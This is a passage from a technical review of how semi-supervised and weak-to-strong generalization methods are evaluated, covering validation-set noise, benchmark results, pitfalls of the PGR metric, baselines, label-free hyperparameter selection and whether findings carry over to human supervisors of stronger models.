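For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this bound gives about 18,400 examples. That covers the worst case. At an error rate of 13%, about 4,300 examples are enough, which is still more than the 4,000 labels used for training on CIFAR-10. With 100 validation images at the same error rate, the margin is between 6 and 7 points, wider than the gap between the worst and best semi-supervised methods in the table.

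Scoring two methods on the same images cancels some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the hard images. Oliver and colleagues compared methods this way on images of house numbers, but with validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, the differences were still too noisy to rank the methods.

### What later benchmarks adopted

In *USB*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) implemented 14 methods in shared code and tested them on 15 tasks, five each with images, text and sound. Starting from pretrained networks cut the time needed to test FixMatch on one graphics processor from 335 days for an older set of five image tasks to 39 days for all 15 tasks. They also reported the labels-only baseline throughout. The table counts the settings in which a method did worse than that baseline.

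| Method | Images (9 settings) | Text (10) | Sound (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean Teacher | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| FixMatch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FlexMatch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AdaMatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer methods are clearly safer, but they can still fail when labels are very scarce. FixMatch did worse than the baseline in only one case, sorting news stories by topic with 40 labels, where its error rate was 22.8% and the baseline's was 15.0%. With 200 labels, FixMatch's error rate was 11.4% and the baseline's was 13.0%.

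The advice about validation sets had less effect. For film reviews, Wang and colleagues trained on as few as 20 labels but used another 2,000 to choose the best version of each model. For images, they had no validation set and reported each network's best checkpoint, which makes every score somewhat too high.

Zhang and colleagues were stricter in their 2025 benchmark for pretrained image models, choosing all settings without extra labels. Their average results over 12 settings with one common type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning suggest where the improvement came from.

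| Training | Student: CLIP | Student: DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| Self-training on its own pseudolabels | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Pseudolabels from two fine-tuned versions of the same model | 59.3% | 56.7% |
| Pseudolabels from versions of both models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Training a student on its own pseudolabels made it slightly worse. For DINOv2, nearly all of the gain over training on labels alone came after CLIP was added to the teachers. Much of that gain may therefore come from CLIP's pretraining rather than from the unlabelled images.

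Tuning still makes it hard to tell where a gain comes from. *SemiScope* (2026), on security data, includes a useful control that leaves the semi-supervised step at its default settings and uses all 100 tuning trials on the final classifier. If this control does as well as tuning everything, the gain comes from the better classifier.

The best score among many variants tends to overstate how good that variant is. *Not All Unlabeled Data Are Equal* (2026) tests three semi-supervised methods for predicting properties of molecules, with four ways of choosing unlabelled molecules and six amounts of them. That makes 72 combinations per dataset, and one of its tables lists the best combination for each dataset. Even if all 72 were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best would look about 2.4 standard errors better than it really was. Scoring it on labels that weren't used to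 choose it removes this bias.

### Where PGR misleads

A PGR of 0.5 is much less reliable when the teacher, student and ceiling scores are 88%, 89% and 90% than when they are 60%, 75% and 90%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 89% has a standard error of about one point. A one-point change in the student's score would move the first PGR to 0 or 1, but would change the second by only about 0.03.

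It helps to compare the two models question by question. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 60 of the 1,000 questions, and the student is right on 35 of those. The student then leads by one percentage point. If the models were equally good, the student would lead by at least this much about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of a gain.

A small gap on one task can also distort the average PGR. Suppose one task has a PGR of 0.5, and another has scores of 88% for the weak model, 87% for the student and 88.5% for the ceiling. The second PGR is −2 and the mean is −0.75, even though the student gained 15 points on the first task and lost only one on the second. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their language tasks, which is less sensitive to such outliers. Another option is to divide the total gain by the total gap, which gives 0.46 here.

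The ceiling model must be trained carefully, because a poor ceiling inflates PGR. With a teacher at 60% and a student at 75%, a well-trained ceiling of 90% gives a PGR of 0.5, but a badly tuned one of 80% gives 0.75. If the student gets extra training or easier examples, the ceiling model should get them too. Otherwise PGR combines their effect with that of the weak labels, as happened when a student trained on filtered chess puzzles outperformed its ceiling.

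A worse teacher can also raise PGR. If a student scores 80% whatever labels it gets, and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.5 with a teacher that scores 70% and 0.75 with one that scores 50%.

PGR values from different metrics aren't comparable either. EleutherAI calculated PGR from the probability that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Predicting "yes" too often lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change this probability, which depends only on how the model ranks examples.

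An average score doesn't show which mistakes remain. Two students might each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but if only one has low confidence in its wrong answers, a person who reviews low-confidence answers will catch many of that student's errors and few of the other's. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines students that are confidently wrong in their teachers' blind spots. In tests of four training pipelines, variance in the student's confidence scores looked promising as an early warning and was more informative than the covariance between student and teacher.

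### The comparisons a claim needs

PGR leaves out what the student could do before training, and what it could have learned from a few correct labels. An invented example shows why both matter:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% |
| Student, prompted without training | 72% |
| Student trained on 100 true labels | 79% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 81% |
| Ceiling | 90% |

Despite a high performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.7, training on the weak labels added only 9 points to what the student could already do, and beat training on 100 true labels by 2 points. If 100 true labels are cheap to collect, the weak ones may not be worth using.

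A fair test of the prompted student uses several wordings and a few worked examples. Burns and colleagues found that prompting the largest models with weakly labelled examples rivalled plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting, so that method did add something.

A student that scores below its teacher before training can still contribute a lot to the final result. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* considers how a student at 60% and a teacher at 70% can produce a trained student at 75%. The teacher's score alone doesn't explain this result. If the two models' errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, so the trained student can exceed both scores by combining what each gets right.

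The baseline trained on a few true labels should get every true label that the weak-to-strong method used, including those used to train a filter or choose when to stop. In experiments where a small model stands in for a person, the baseline should not get the labels that trained this teacher, because they represent what the person already knows and the student is meant to learn without them.

### Choosing settings without true labels

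Held-out weak labels are a poor guide for early stopping and for choosing the learning rate, the length of training and the weight of the confidence loss, because a student scores higher on them when it copies its teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. This is a sensible compromise, because settings tuned on tasks that people can check can be used on a task they can't, provided that the tasks are similar enough. The risk is that a method won't transfer. Wen and colleagues tried two of the AI agents' methods from April 2026 on new datasets, and one of them worked on mathematics but not on code.

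Another approach is to score each setting without labels. Zhang and colleagues computed seven such scores, most of which measure how cleanly a network groups the unlabelled images, and chose the setting with the best average rank. Its accuracy was on average 2.6 points away from that of the best available setting, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. The best single score did nearly as well, at 2.8 points, but the worst was off by 12.0, so combining scores mainly protects against relying on a bad one. None of the scores measures whether a neat group has the right label, so a student that has cleanly learned its teacher's mistake could also score well.

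Imperfect validation labels are sometimes enough for choosing settings. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) describes tests that do this with partial labels, which give each example several candidate classes, one of them correct. This works only if the correct class is among the candidates, and a weak teacher's labels don't guarantee that.

A few true labels can also correct an error estimate based on many model-made ones. Suppose an automatic evaluator estimates a student's error rate at 6% on 10,000 unlabelled examples. On 200 examples with true labels, the evaluator's estimate is 3 points too low, so the corrected figure is 9%. If the evaluator is usually right, this correction varies less from sample to sample than an error rate measured on the 200 examples alone. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) covers methods that use both kinds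 of label to choose a hyperparameter setting while limiting the probability that the setting's true error exceeds a stated maximum.

All of these guarantees need some true labels. EleutherAI tried interventions that helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and similarly concluded that someone has to verify that a student generalized as intended, using a signal more reliable than unaided human judgement.

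### When the teacher is a person

Even a carefully measured gain may not carry over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the future case they care about, and both probably make the results look too good.

One difference is pretraining leakage. The student models had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, such as answers to simple science questions. A future model may have learned a superhuman skill without ever seeing anyone demonstrate it, which could make the skill harder to bring out. The other difference is that models trained on human writing may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes.

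In EleutherAI's suggested framing, the weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's rule than for the true one, but the student starts out favouring the true rule. Suppose the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 for the true rule, and each label on which the rules differ doubles the odds of the teacher's rule. Ten such labels make the odds about even. If the starting odds are only 10 to 1, four such labels put the teacher's rule ahead. Leakage raises the starting odds of the true rule in today's experiments, and the student's familiarity with human mistakes would lower them when the teacher is a person.

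Burns and colleagues best addressed the concern about leakage with an image experiment, in which AlexNet supplied labels for student models pretrained on images without class labels. They trained only a linear classifier on the students' features and got a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.4 to 0.6. The students can't have seen the answers during pretraining, so leaked labels aren't necessary for a gain. But people can easily recognise the objects in these photographs, and the features may group them much as people do, so the experiment is weaker evidence about skills that no person has.

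The 2026 checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues found that students from later in pretraining beat their teacher and early ones didn't. This doesn't settle the question, because a later checkpoint has both been trained on more text about the task and learned better general features, and the study doesn't separate the two. It did find that students gained most when a linear classifier could easily extract the right answers from their features before fine-tuning. In one set of Pythia checkpoints, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance, and it predicted performance better than pretraining loss did. A cleaner test of leakage would remove text about the task from the pretraining data and train the student again, which is expensive.

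One of that study's two datasets uses human preferences as its true labels, as does the reward-modelling data from 2023. A student that beats its teacher on that dataset has become better at predicting what people prefer. This is useful, but it is close to imitating people's judgments, which would be a failure if those judgments were wrong.

The evidence on imitation is weaker. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but they had not been pretrained to predict small models. In early experiments with artificial label errors, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. This is mildly reassuring, although human mistakes may be more convincing than artificial ones.

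Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check: having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as teachers. The supervisors could also be adults labelling material outside their expertise, with experts supplying the true labels. Before any training, one could measure how many of the novices' mistakes the student model already makes. If complementary knowledge drives the gain, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* argues, a large overlap would suggest that the novices' labels will help less.
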